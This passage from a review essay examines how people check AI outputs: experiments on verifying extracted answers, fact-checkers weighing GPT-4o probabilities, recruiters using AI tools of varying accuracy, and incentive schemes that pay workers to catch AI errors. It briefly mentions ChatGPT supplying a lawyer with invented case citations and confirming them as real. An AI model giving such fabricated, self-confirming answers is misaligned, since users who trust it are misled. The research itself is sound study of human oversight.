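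Their measure of overreliance is also an outcome, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. A participant who traced the route carefully and made a mistake counts the same as one who accepted the suggestion at a glance. This difference matters because 11 of the 18 misled students in the plant experiments had opened every necessary reading. The word "overreliance" also conflicts with the theory. If people sensibly decide that a check isn't worth the effort, they will accept some wrong answers, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard they aren't relying on the AI too much.

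### Checking an AI's answers against the source

A more recent experiment used a kind of task that people now give to language models. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 Americans judge answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. Each participant judged 15 answers, and on average 30% were wrong. The researchers planted the wrong answers because the model's own were all correct.

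One group could open the full article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third an explanation from a language model. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the same model produced both the answers and the explanations. The researchers had instructed it to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes identified a wrong answer as wrong.

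The table's two middle columns don't appear in the paper. They follow from its figures for acceptance and overall accuracy, if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| What participants could open | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 4.1 |
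| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 5.4 |

Participants with AI explanations were the fastest and caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy, 81%, wasn't significantly lower than the 86% of the group with full articles, because they also rejected very few right answers. Whether the explanations are a bargain depends on the stakes. Per 100 answers, they save about 34 minutes compared with the full article and let through about 10 more errors, so they pay off only if a missed error costs less than three or four minutes. (Counting the right answers that they save from rejection would raise that figure somewhat.)

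Irons and colleagues use 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate because 70% of the answers were right. The group with full articles accepted 71.5%, but this included about a quarter of the wrong answers, offset by right answers that the group rejected. Acceptance rates and counts of missed faults are both poor benchmarks because people can reach the right number while making wrong decisions.

The group with explanations seems mainly to have overrated them as a way of checking. All three groups trusted their supporting material about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7 out of 7, although the explanations exposed far fewer errors than the articles or paragraphs. Steven Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real.

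A weak check can then raise a user's opinion of the AI. Participants with explanations rejected 13.5% of the answers, although 30% were wrong. If they took their own verdicts as correct, they would have understated the AI's error rate by a factor m of 2.2. This would explain their higher trust, and Irons and colleagues suggest something similar. But it can't be the full explanation, because the group with three paragraphs rejected the most answers and trusted the AI as much as the group with full articles. Across all participants, trust and acceptance were clearly correlated (0.57), but the researchers asked about trust only at the end, so accepting answers could have led to trust as easily as trust led to accepting them.

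We also can't learn much from the experiment about whether people will check at all, because the researchers excluded any article for which a participant hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, and replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded. The exclusions make sense for comparing different kinds of support, but they remove the people who checked least. The AI's accuracy was also the same for everyone, so the experiment couldn't measure how accuracy affects checking.

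### Measuring belief and checking together

To isolate the effect of overestimating an algorithm's accuracy, an experiment would have to change what people believe about its error rate, keep the stakes and the effort required for each check fixed, and record both the belief and the checks. Lijo came close by telling AI reviewers an error rate and counting their lookups. Each of the experiments with people described here fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

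Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with wrong answers from AI. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table, including the maze experiments, examined reliance, while six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None examined both scepticism and verification. Researchers often try to make people more sceptical, observe that they accept fewer wrong answers, and assume that this is because they checked the answers.

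Some of the studies in the review did try to change beliefs. In one, medical students saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but it had no detectable effect on how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, people who read descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI system tended to fail got better at detecting its errors in all three types of task tested. Such descriptions raise the believed error rate for only some predictions, so users can focus their checking where errors are likely. They may also show users what an error looks like, which would improve their checks even if their beliefs about accuracy stayed the same.

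## Fact-checkers: less effort without overrated accuracy

One way to distinguish low effort from overrated accuracy is to tell people how likely each prediction is to be right and record how hard they work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this with online fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026). The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI's confidence was high, as people who overrate an AI would. But they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

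### The task and the two stages

Participants judged statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and labelled true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and, usually, an estimate of the probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could consult any source before they set a slider to their own probability. Anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with the accuracy of their probabilities.

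The researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding. A participant who saw a rating of 80% or 20% therefore had good reason to think the AI's best guess had an 80% chance of being right.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. This showed how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. The researchers used the results to predict how well other ways of dividing the work would perform. In a second stage, they tested five arrangements with 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each. One arrangement showed participants no AI probabilities, which provides a baseline for effort.

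Agarwal and colleagues measured effort by the time participants spent on each statement, their clicks on the search link, and their own reports of whether they had used an outside source. They inferred how much participants trusted the AI from how far its probabilities moved participants' answers, but didn't ask them how accurate they thought the AI was.

### How much less people looked

A participant with correct beliefs has good reason to check less when the AI is confident. Ignoring the $20 lottery, a perfect check is worth 17.5 cents (half of 35 cents) when the AI's guess has a 50% chance of being right, but 1.75 cents when that chance is 95%.

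In the first stage, participants spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement. They took about 40% less time when the AI gave a statement a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. Participants who couldn't see the AI's probabilities were also more accurate on the statements it predicted with high confidence, so those statements were probably easier, which may explain some of the difference in time.

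The second stage gives a cleaner comparison. When participants could see the AI's probability, they used outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, clicked the search link for 37% instead of 42%, and took 45 seconds instead of 48. These measures fell by 8% to 11%. Participants saved about 7 seconds when the AI's probability was above 75%, 4 seconds when it was below 25%, and only 1 second in between.

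The evidence on time is a little fragile. Each participant worked under all five arrangements in random order. Counting only each person's first arrangement, people took almost exactly as long with the AI's probability as without it (57.8 and 57.6 seconds), but this smaller comparison is too imprecise to rule out a saving of 3 or 4 seconds.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort would have made participants only 0.1 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer from their own information, without the AI's. The drop was 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, but these were uncommon.

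### Too much faith in their own research

Participants were right about 73.5% of the time in the first stage, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants' own research helped, and they were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better to accept the AI's guess. In one arrangement of the second stage, for example, participants who saw a probability of 81% were right only 78% of the time.

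People could fall short in this way because they distrust the AI or because they are overconfident in what they found themselves. Answers from participants who saw no AI probabilities help to separate these explanations because they reflect only the participants' own information. If these participants say "90%" about statements that turn out to be true 75% of the time, their information justifies a probability of only 75%. The researchers estimated how good people's information was at each level of effort, and assumed that equal effort produced equally good information when the AI's probability was visible. They could then work out how participants had combined their own information with the AI's probability.

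A simple version of the calculation uses odds. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a participant's own research, properly valued, gives it a 20% chance. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4. If the two sources are independent, she should multiply the odds to get 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%.

Participants behaved as if they first raised the AI's odds to the power of 0.8 and their own to the power of 1.6. A power of 1 would be correct for both. The table applies these estimates to the invented statement.

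| How she weighs the evidence | Probability that the statement is true | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| As participants did | 39% | false |
| Correct weight on the AI only | 49% | false |
| Correct weight on her own research only | 59% | true |
| Both weights correct | 69% | true |

Across the whole experiment, correcting the weight participants gave the AI would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, while correcting the weight they gave their own information would have raised it by 1.7. Their raw answers also showed too much confidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

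If participants had overrated the AI, we would expect the weight they gave it to be above 1. It was slightly below 1, so an average tendency to overrate the AI can't explain the drop in effort. A rival explanation is overconfidence in one's own information, which can reduce effort because someone who already feels sure has little reason to look anything up. The participants who used no outside sources were especially overconfident.

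The researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance, and it relies on strong assumptions. It estimates one rule for all participants, so it could miss a minority who overrated the AI. It also assumes that the three measures capture every change in effort that matters, so it would miss any participants who spent as long on a page but read it less attentively, as some of the plant operators seem to have done.

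The result may not apply to professionals either. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found the opposite pattern among radiologists, who raised the AI's odds to an exponent of only 0.26 and their own to 0.87. Neither group gave the AI too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

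### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The fact-checkers all used the same AI, whereas Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

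Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AI tools. Those with a tool were told that its recommendations were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The recruiters first practised on 12 applications, eight of them with the AI, and learned after each one whether their decision had been correct. The results below cover the other 32 applications and adjust for differences between recruiters.

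| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% tool. Agarwal and colleagues probably mean this result when they cite a fall of "nearly 40%" and call their own effect smaller than some others. But they compare people with and without AI, and on that comparison Dell'Acqua found hardly any crowd-out. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent only a little over a second less on each application than those without AI, which could be due to chance. The 38% gap arose mainly because recruiters with the 75% tool took 10 seconds longer than those without AI. The groups didn't clearly differ in how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application.

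The evidence is weak for the paper's best-known finding, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, the advantage of the 75% tool was clearer, but only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. He also notes that the tools' descriptions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure, which could have affected behaviour too. One tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes".

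Dell'Acqua didn't ask recruiters to estimate the AI's accuracy. He told them the figure, let them test it in practice, and asked at the end how far they agreed with statements such as "I trusted AI's recommendations", so we can't tell whether those with the 85% tool believed it was right 85% or 95% of the time. Their decisions suggest they relied on it too little, since they overrode 26% of its recommendations when only about 15% were wrong. Recruiters with the nearly perfect tool overrode 15%, although they had been told fewer than 1% were wrong.

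In Dell'Acqua's formal model, too, people can make less effort without overestimating the AI's accuracy. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by making an effort, and would give up at most a tenth of the value of a correct decision to avoid that effort. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she makes the effort and all her decisions are correct. If it is right 95% of the time, she follows it and 5% of her decisions are wrong. She is better off because she loses only 5% of the value on average, but the firm gets worse decisions than it did with the less accurate AI. Firms also get worse decisions when calibrated workers delegate too much to an AI.

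### Paying people to look for rare errors

An employer could try to solve this problem by paying more for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises their result. In both versions, the worker knows the AI's true error rate.

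Suppose checking an item takes a worker $1 worth of effort and always exposes any error. Her employer can't see whether she checks, so it pays a bonus for each item that is correct. If the AI errs in 10% of items, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90% to 100%. Checking is worth the effort only if a tenth of the bonus is at least $1, so the bonus must be at least $10. If the AI errs in 1% of items, the minimum bonus is $100. In general, the minimum is $1 divided by the error rate r.

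The next table assumes that each error that gets through costs the employer $5,000.

| AI's error rate | Loss prevented per check | Worker's effort | Bonus needed per item | Employer's gain from paying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $1 | $10 | $490 |
| 2% | $100 | $1 | $50 | $50 |
| 1% | $50 | $1 | $100 | −$50 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $1 | $1,000 | −$995 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents an average loss of $50 and takes $1 of effort, but the employer won't pay for it. The worker would collect the bonus 99% of the time without checking, so nearly all of it rewards her for the AI's accuracy. With these figures, a check is worth the effort at any error rate above 0.02%, but paying for it with a bonus is worthwhile only above about 1.4%.

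Overrating the AI makes the problem worse. A worker who believes the error rate is r/m instead of r needs a bonus m times as large. If she thinks the AI errs in 5% of items when the true figure is 10%, the employer must offer $20 instead of $10. Correcting her belief would reduce the required bonus to $10, but no lower. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies both problems together by examining how workers' misperception of an AI affects their effort as the AI improves.

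The paradox depends on the kind of contract. Yin and colleagues allow payments that depend on accuracy in more complicated ways, and show that the amount needed still grows without limit, though perhaps much more slowly. But they assume that payments can't be negative. If the employer could fine the worker $100 for each error she missed, she would have the same reason to check, and she would pay nothing if she caught every error. Courts impose similar penalties when they sanction lawyers for invented citations.

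Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. Suppose the employer puts a known mistake into 5% of items and pays $20 for each one the worker catches. Checking an item is then worth 5% of $20, or $1, however rarely the AI itself errs. The employer also pays an average of $1 per item, plus the expense of preparing the mistakes. This should work even if the worker believes the AI never makes errors, provided she knows about the planted ones and can't tell which items contain them.

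Oversight also becomes cheaper if people can tell when the AI is likely to fail, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative notes in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. A worker who knows that a third of the items in a group are wrong needs a bonus of only $3 to check them. The fact-checkers had this kind of help because each statement came with its own probability.

### What a newer model leaves for people to do

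In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement accepted the AI's answer when its probability was above 69% or below 33% and sent the other statements to people. This arrangement was right 74.9% of the time. People who judged every statement themselves were right 72.3% of the time when they could see the AI's probability and 68.9% of the time when they couldn't.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They had both models rate 5,000 of the statements and assumed people would respond to any given probability as they had in 2024. The table shows the estimates, for which the newer model had web access.

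| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge every statement with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| People judge only the uncertain statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people judge | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, asking people to judge every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points, because they would overrule too many correct answers. More effort wouldn't necessarily help, since the main problem is how much weight they give to what they find.

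Sending people only the uncertain statements would still help, but the gain over the AI alone falls from about 2.3 points to only 0.4. The newer model's probabilities are seldom close to 50%, and most of the statements left for people have probabilities near 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139 and get about four more of them right than the model would alone. At 47 seconds per statement, each extra correct answer would take roughly 27 minutes of work, compared with about 15 minutes for GPT-4o. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because people spend longer than average on uncertain statements.

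The model's real error rate is probably well below 13.6%. The researchers examined 20 of the answers counted as wrong and found that the database's label was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that share held for all such answers, the model would be wrong about 5% of the time. For some of the four extra "correct" answers, people might then have merely agreed with a faulty label, in which case each real correction would take even longer than 27 minutes.
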